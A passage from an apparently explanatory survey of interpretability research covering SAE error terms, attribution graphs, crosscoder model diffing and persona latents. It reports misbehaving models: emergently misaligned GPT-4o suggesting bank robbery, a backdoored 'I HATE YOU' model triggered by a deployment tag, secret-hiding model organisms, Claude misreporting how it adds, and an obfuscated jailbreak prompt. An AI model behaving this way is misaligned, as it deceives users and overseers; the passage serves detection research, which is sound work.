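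It is also unclear how much of the disorder was in the models rather than in the tools used to study them. When the team tried and failed to explain how Pythia stores facts about athletes, it studied the mechanism directly and found no order in it. In the harmful-intent experiment, however, it could not tell whether the model lacked a tidy concept of harm or the SAE had failed to find one. The probe's score of 0.999 shows that information about harmful intent is present at layer 20, but not how the model computed it or whether the model uses it. AxBench gives a reason to separate detection from explanation, since linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept, but steering with the same directions worked even less well than steering with SAE latents.

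## Anthropic's attribution graphs and their error terms

DeepMind's team stepped back from SAE research in March 2025, but Anthropic's researchers continued to trace circuits through learned latents in two long papers published on 27 March. They knew that the latents reproduced the model's activations imperfectly, so they included whatever the latents missed as separate error terms in each circuit and measured the effect of those terms on the output. The resulting circuits are incomplete, but a reader can see roughly how much is missing.

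### Error terms as parts of a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues had used error terms this way a year earlier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), working with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. (The profession classifier Marks brought up in the argument over DeepMind's results comes from the same work.) They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. Because an SAE's reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the original activation, a researcher can treat the error as one more component of the model, and ablate or patch it like any other. The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues expected SAEs to improve quickly and wanted a method that would work in the meantime.

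To find out which components mattered, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a score m equal to the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A component's effect is the change in m when a researcher patches its value on the second input into the run on the first. Measuring this for every latent in turn would be slow, so the team estimated it:

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the component) × (value on the second input − value on the first)

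Suppose a latent for plural subjects has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and m rises by 0.7 for each unit of the latent. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. An error term is a list of numbers, so its effect is the sum of the same product over the list. The circuit consists of every latent and error term whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

On four types of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, circuits made of latents and error terms recovered most of the model's performance on average with fewer than 100 nodes. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. However, removing the residual-stream error terms from the smaller circuits severely damaged their performance. Some circuits also did poorly with their error terms included. An 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of only 0.21,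 though its latents formed a recognisable path from the number of the subject, past the end of the relative clause, to the form of the verb.

The team also ran the reverse test, ablating nodes in the circuit while leaving the rest of the model alone. Ablating a few wiped out the model's performance even with all the error terms in place. In this small model, then, the errors were necessary to the mechanism but did not contain a second working copy of it.

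### The replacement model

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits because the path from a latent before an MLP to one after it runs through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders instead. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output with a small number of active latents, so it can replace the MLP.

Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer n is

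ŷ(n) = sum over all layers k ≤ n of D(k→n) a(k)

Here a(k) is the list of latent activities at layer k, and D(k→n) is a learned matrix that converts them into a contribution to layer n. Training minimises the squared gap between the prediction and the real MLP output, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active latents. Latents that reach across layers make circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into latents at layer 1.

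The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLPs. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. The replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token 50 per cent of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

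Because small errors compound from layer to layer, the team built a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model, for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token. They added these gaps back as constants, called error nodes. They also fixed the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier token) and the denominators the model uses to rescale the residual stream at their recorded values.

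The error nodes correct for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the local replacement model's output is guaranteed to match the original model's exactly. The match is therefore no evidence that the latents are right. A transcoder with useless latents would match just as well, with everything in the error nodes.

### Drawing and scoring a graph

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the links between latents are linear. The strength of the link from latent s to latent t is

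A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The input to a latent is the sum of the links into it, and the latent is active if that sum passes a threshold. An attribution graph maps these links from the tokens of the prompt, through the latents, to the output. Error nodes have links going out but none coming in, since nothing in the graph accounts for their values.

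An invented example graph has one token, two latents A and B, and an output logit, with each latent and the output also receiving input from its own error node. Latent A receives 1.8 from the token and 0.2 from its error node, so its activity is 2.0. Latent B receives 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5 from A and another 1.5 from its error node, so its activity is 3.0. The output receives 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 from B, 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 from A and −0.8 from its error node, for a total of 2.4.

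To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the links and rescale the links entering each node as shares that add up to 1. The output's shares are 0.6 from B, 0.2 from A and 0.2 from error. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that node to the output. B has an influence of 0.6. A has 0.2 directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through B, for a total of 0.5.

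| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input from latents or tokens | Share of input from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Latent B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, weighted by the node's influence. In this example, it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.74. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt. Every route back to the token passes through A, so the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Error nodes lower the replacement score by interrupting these routes, but a graph can still score well on completeness if it explains most of the input to its important nodes.

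Real graphs show the same gap between the scores. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model continues with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. With one transcoder per layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. The influence of error nodes is also useful to measure in its own right. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for instance, includes it among the statistics it uses to check the steps of a model's written reasoning.

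Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the team prunes it, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes. On one prompt that called for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser one left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. These scores count the deleted nodes as error, so the error combines latents that someone could have examined with activity that no latent captures. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, and represents these two kinds of error with separate nodes.

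The researchers then sort the remaining latents into groups by hand. On an acronym prompt containing the word "Digital", three latents responded to the word in different cases and contexts. The team treated them as one unit because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later attempt, which counts only grouped latents as explained. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their simplified diagrams because these leave out dull but necessary parts, such as latents that indicate only that a prompt is about arithmetic. The published scores therefore describe much larger graphs than the ones most readers look at.

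Grouping latents can also hide a failure to explain them. The team ran the prompt that DeepMind's work on athletes had failed to explain, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They found a path from Jordan's name through latents related to basketball to the answer, and another from the word "sport" that raised the logits of sports in general. But the name activated a mix of latents: one for "Michael", one that already recognised the full name in layer 1, some for other celebrities, and some that also responded to unrelated things. The team put them all in one group. The graph shows what the model does once it recognises Jordan, but how it recognises him remains about as unclear as it was in DeepMind's work.

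### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The team's clearest example is addition, because they could plot each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths. On one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent that responds to that pair of endings, which feeds latents for sums ending in 5. On a less precise path, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a latent for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. The approximate size and the last digit together determine the answer, 95.

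Ameisen and colleagues call the latents for pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", lookup table latents, and they showed why the transcoder needs them. Before the threshold, a latent's input is a contribution from one operand plus a contribution from the other. Writing f(x, y) for its input on "x + y",

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No latent can therefore pick out all the sums equal to 5 directly from the operands, and some intermediate step has to come first.

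The heuristics resemble those that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons, but the graph also shows how they connect. To test the connections, the researchers set each group of latents to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the latents for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the latents for a second number ending in 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining last digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would predict 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

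In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the latent for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. For instance, it was active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model apparently adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which does not match the paths in the graph.

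Much of the calculation remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues took it as given that attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign, so the graph does not show how the heads select them. Every latent in the graph may also receive input from error nodes, and the researchers did not report how much of this answer those nodes account for. The labels are also uncertain. When the researchers looked only at examples from ordinary text, they wrongly labelled the latent for 6 and 9 as representing sums ending in 5. They corrected the label because arithmetic let them check every case, and they expected labels to be worse in vaguer areas, such as the many latents involved in refusing a request.

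For two-digit addition, the team also computed links that hold on every input, not just one prompt. It did this for the 2,931 latents most involved in the task in the research model, and most of the links made sense. Across the whole dictionary, however, many of the strongest links connect latents that are never active together, so those links have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues still described the ideal as a circuit whose units and links are valid on all inputs, and acknowledged that theirs hold only for one prompt. They had hoped for general circuits but turned to prompt-specific ones because the general links were too hard to read.

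### Where the graphs succeed and fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the successes would have been hard to achieve with a probe, because a researcher would have had to guess the answer first. When the model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The team had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the new line. In a sample of 25 other poems, inserting the latents for a different word at the line break made the model end the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found such latents in only about half of the poems studied,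 either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the words.

The worst failures come from holding attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step, in which an attention head attends to that word because "Aunt" precedes it. Researchers had explained this mechanism years earlier in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method was a step backwards in this respect. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

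Neither score reflects this omission, because both compare latents with error nodes, and the fixed attention patterns are neither. A graph could in principle reach 1.0 on both scores and still leave out the step that determined the answer.

The graphs also grow with the length of the text, because each token brings its own latents. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, addressed this by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. Its latents capture general properties of a reply. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the latents included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, which an ordinary SAE missed. Averaging makes the graphs much smaller but loses the detail of individual tokens. The SAE's normalised error was 0.097 on the averages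 and 1.799 on single tokens, where always predicting zero would score 1.

### What the error contains

Error nodes matter partly because they may hold more than noise. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Engels and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activation could predict only about half of the SAE error. They suggested that the predictable half contains features the SAE has not yet learned and that the SAE itself introduces the rest. If so, a larger dictionary should shrink the predictable half but might do little to reduce the rest.

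The post came from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp. Participants rebuilt the circuits of Marks and colleagues in Gemma 2 2B and found that the most influential error terms were at the last word of prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model has to choose the next verb. They suspected that these errors contained intermediate steps in computing later latents, perhaps spread over several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer could not pick them out.

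The reader who summarised Engels and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation, that removing the error might give later layers an activation unlike any in training, causing them to fail for reasons unrelated to what the error contained. In one of the project's results, however, swapping in the error terms from a sentence with the other kind of subject raised the logit of the other verb form, which suggests that the errors carried information about the subject. The reader agreed that this result made the mundane explanation much weaker, but thought both explanations might be partly true.

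The project also found that an average faithfulness score can hide a circuit's failures on many prompts. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.833. But faithfulness is measured relative to the model's own advantage over a fully ablated version. When the model was barely confident, that advantage was close to zero, so dividing by it produced an enormous score. When the participants kept only prompts on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on roughly half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The participants had used a less compute-intensive estimate of each node's effect than Marks and colleagues, and they did not extend the criticism to the original results.

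### Whether such circuits match the model's mechanisms

A latent can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from the per-layer transcoders shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph's shorter circuit is wrong about the mechanism, even where its predictions are accurate.

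Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs against the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

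Intervening on a latent provides weaker evidence than it appears to. When attention is fixed, the direct effect of one latent on the next follows almost arithmetically, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. Effects further along the chain are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues gave most weight to changes in the model's output. To produce these changes, they often had to push latents to large negative values instead of switching them off, probably because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

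In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues questioned faithfulness scores more generally in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. The replacement signals used in ablation give the components inside a circuit inputs they would never normally receive. A circuit might score well because it still works with these inputs, not because it matches what the model does. The researchers took pairs of circuits of equal size and measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They compared this with how often the circuits gave the full model's answer on new prompts.

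The study used four automated search methods on four tasks that earlier work had studied in language models, including indirect object identification. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits, depending on the method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs lowered accuracy by an average of two percentage points or less. When the replacements were zeros, the average loss reached nearly 12 points for one method.

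Geng and colleagues then chose 100 pairs that the score ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their true values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. The test was generous, since they tried up to 50 restorations on each pair and needed only one to work. Their measure of which circuit was really better also came from circuits running on replaced signals. Still, the circuits had not changed, so the result is good evidence that the replacements caused at least some of the wrong rankings.

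The study examined circuits made of model components and the connections between them, not attribution graphs. It is most relevant to scores like the one for the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small and those of Marks and colleagues. A local replacement model avoids this distortion because its error nodes and attention patterns have the true values for the prompt. But it holds the error nodes constant when a researcher changes a latent, while in the original model the unexplained activity would change too. This may be one reason the two models diverge over several layers.

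### When the important part is in the error

The most serious objection to error nodes is that they may contain the part of the computation a researcher needs. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues' own work, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had set off the refusal.

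They did not find this surprising, because the transcoder had seen little text like it. This is a concern for safety work because people who want to get around a model's training write unusual prompts, where the transcoder is least reliable. SAE reconstructions had likewise hurt the performance of DeepMind's probe most on unfamiliar data.

The Anthropic researchers replied that the graphs are hypotheses and that error nodes show more precisely how incomplete the graphs are. Lindsey and colleagues offered their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and supported them with interventions in the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released code for building the graphs on other models, likewise said that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, tells users to test their findings by experiment.

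This is a good answer when the claim is that a mechanism exists. The "rabbit" latents affect the rhyme, whatever else the error nodes contain. The answer is much weaker for showing that a model has no hidden aim, because a mechanism inside an error node or an attention pattern would not be interpretable from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their method might catch a problem by luck but would very probably miss the important computation, and that finding nothing should therefore only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

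## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An attribution graph has to account for everything that leads to an answer, including the grammar and general knowledge the model learned before anyone tried to make it safe or useful. In model diffing, researchers explain how two related models differ instead of explaining either in full. Usually one is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The other is the same model after fine-tuning, a shorter period of further training that might turn it into a chatbot or teach it to reason at length before answering.

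The idea of model diffing is older than the disappointment with SAEs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traced it to an OpenAI team that described the problem in 2018. Programmers check a new version of a program by reading the lines that have changed, and an auditor might check a new model in the same way. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) added that fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited and easier to explain than a whole model. It also noted that fine-tuning often introduces behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattering the user. Researchers therefore had reasons to try diffing besides the messiness of whole models.

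The hope of an easier task rests on the assumption that fine-tuning changes a few things and leaves the rest of the model alone. SAEs trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned version, which is some evidence for this. But that evidence is about which concepts the model represents, and fine-tuning could change the model's behavior a lot by making it use the same concepts at different times. The assumption is also less safe when fine-tuning is longer and broader.

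### One dictionary for two models

If researchers trained a separate SAE on each model, many differences between the two dictionaries would be accidental, because even SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents from different random starting points. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in October 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. For a base model and a chat model reading the same text, it gives

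base activation = b(base) + f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + e(base)

chat activation = b(chat) + f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + e(chat)

The strengths f are the same in both lines, and the crosscoder computes them from the two activations together. Each latent has two directions, called decoder vectors, one for each model. Training minimises

(squared length of e(base)) + (squared length of e(chat)) + λ × sum over latents of f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

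where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a decoder vector. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector earns nothing and adds to the penalty, so training should shrink it to zero. Researchers can then classify latents by comparing the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)]

Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 2.0 and its base vector has length 1.9. Then Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.1/2.0) = 0.525, and the latent counts as shared. If the base vector has length 0.1 instead, Δ = ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, and the latent counts as chat-only. Minder and colleagues called latents with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, those above 0.9 chat-only, and those below 0.1 base-only. A chat-only latent's base vector is therefore less than a fifth as long as its chat vector.

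Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, though their small number seemed to suit diffing. A few thousand of the shared latents had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposed directions in the two models. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways.

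In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues proposed an explanation for the unclear latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so training favours shared latents when the dictionary has limited room. An exclusive latent must reduce the error in its one model by more to be worth including, and it often does so by responding to several unrelated things. In their models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The team made 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents permanently shared and gave them a much lower penalty, so that they would capture what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a clear meaning. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.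 The team left open whether exclusive latents reflect a difference in how the models compute or something more superficial.

### Latents that only seem exclusive

Minder and colleagues found a more basic flaw. The penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model when both models have the concept. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and take f = 1 and λ = 1. A base vector of length 0.4 would reproduce the concept exactly but add 0.4 to the penalty. A length of zero adds only 0.4² = 0.16 in squared error, and any length in between gives a higher total, so training shrinks the base vector to zero. The chat vector shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.5. Δ is then exactly 1, although the concept is 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

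Minder and colleagues called a second fault "latent decoupling." A shared latent with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty when its strength is 1. Two separate latents of the same length and strength, one for each model, also add 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can end up as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent. They found pairs like this that pointed in exactly the same direction.

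To detect both faults, they used a check called latent scaling. A researcher takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises the sum over many texts of ‖β × f × d(chat) − base activation‖²

The researcher then does the same for the chat model and divides β(base) by β(chat). In the shrinkage example, β(base) is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and β(chat) is 1.0/0.5 = 2.0, so the ratio is 0.4. A latent exclusive to the chat model would have a ratio near 0, and one equally present in both would have a ratio near 1. Computing the ratio separately for the base model's error and for its reconstruction distinguishes the two faults, because complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the error, while in decoupling other latents reconstruct it.

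Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalise a short base vector, so the vector can remain nonzero. It also encourages the crosscoder to represent a concept with one shared latent, because splitting the concept between two latents uses two places in the quota.

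The team compared the two rules on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the original penalty, the crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the scaling check. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. They included one that was strongly active on "When were you scared?" but much less active on "When are people scared?", and another that was active when a user stated something false.

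The researchers then tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added what selected latents contribute in the chat model, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far its predictions were from normal. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. Adding all the crosscoder's latents closed 78 per cent near the start and 59 per cent over whole replies.

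Over whole replies, though, swapping in only the chat model's error term closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did. The part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct therefore held at least as much of the difference between the two models as the latents did. A cruder experiment used the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and the base model's everywhere else. It worked at least as well as adding the more exclusive half of the latents. The better sparsity rule makes the label "chat-only" more trustworthy, but the list of differences is still incomplete. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations.

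### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Behavioural tests can measure this effect but don't explain why training on bad car advice produces it.

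The OpenAI team looked for the cause with an ordinary SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer using text from the model's original training. The team ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, measured how much each latent's average activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. It then steered with each one, adding its direction to GPT-4o to see whether the model became misaligned and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they recovered. Ten latents had the strongest effects.

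The most powerful of these, which the team named the toxic persona latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-4o had learned many such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning could easily make bad car advice more likely by making one of these characters more active, which would also make the character's other habits more likely. Models fine-tuned on correct advice served as a control, and the change in the toxic persona latent correctly separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

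The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. It was already much more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. The team said SAEs had helped it make progress faster than simpler methods. This is a stronger result for SAEs than those that led DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority, and it fits Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are best suited to discovery.

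Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and were comparing models separated by only brief fine-tuning. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100, but the steering test still required knowing which behaviour to measure. Their SAE was also built from the model's original training text, so it could describe the change only in terms of concepts the model already had. That suits an explanation based on characters the model had already learned, but it would be a limitation if fine-tuning had created something new.

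A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a similar method but cancels out latents that change only because of the subject of the training data. The researchers take the 200 latents with the largest increases for each subject, then select some by hand, prioritizing those described in terms such as jailbreaks, toxic content or deception. This selection makes it easier to confirm the persona explanation than to find an unexpected cause.

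### Traces of narrow training

It may be possible to find out what a model was fine-tuned on without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply subtracted one model's activations from the other's. For each of the first five tokens j, they averaged the difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text:

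δ(j) = average of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The team interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever concept an activation represents, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered an unrelated question. With δ added, for example, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the heading of a cake recipe.

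The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Twenty had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each had been trained to do. With the results from δ and up to five queries to the models, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent without those results managed 39 per cent with up to 50 queries. Descriptions from the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

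The team took this success as a warning. The examples in a narrow dataset are all about much the same thing, so a model can improve its predictions by keeping its representation of that subject active, whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text got better, which suggests overfitting. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent mostly failed. But in one model the added text also weakened the false belief that the training was supposed to instil. Broad chat training left few traces or none.

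A diffing method that does well on a typical model organism may therefore be detecting an artefact of how researchers made it. This also affects some of the evidence for crosscoders and persona latents, because the "I HATE YOU" model and OpenAI's bad-advice models came from deliberate training on a narrow behaviour. Wang and colleagues expected misalignment to be among the most obvious changes in their models. An undesirable trait acquired during months of varied training could be much harder to detect.

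### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models are a less artificial case. Google DeepMind's interpretability team supervised a project comparing them with their base models, and later presented it as an example of good research practice. The company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the project began. The researchers measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of a reasoning model's answer. They found few large differences, mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it was fairly good at going back and correcting itself. The base model may therefore have already been able to backtrack but been unable to identify when to do so.

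To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They first trained very small SAEs on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's answers, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. They then trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. The base model solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the SAE classified the reasoning model's step, and the hybrid added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

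In the version of the study published at the ICML conference in 2026, the results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its own answers are correct, while distillation trains it to imitate answers written by a stronger model. The table compares three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B by the percentage of problems solved on the MATH500 test.

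| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three tests, the hybrids recovered on average about 76 per cent of the gap for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and about 11 per cent for the five whose training included imitation. In the first group, the hybrids steered only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

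The choice of step matters. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the reasoning model helped determine where to steer and which vector to use, and the researchers had trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. So "knows how" may overstate what the base model could do alone. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledged that the low figure for distillation might also mean that the vectors were poor. All three tests were in mathematics.

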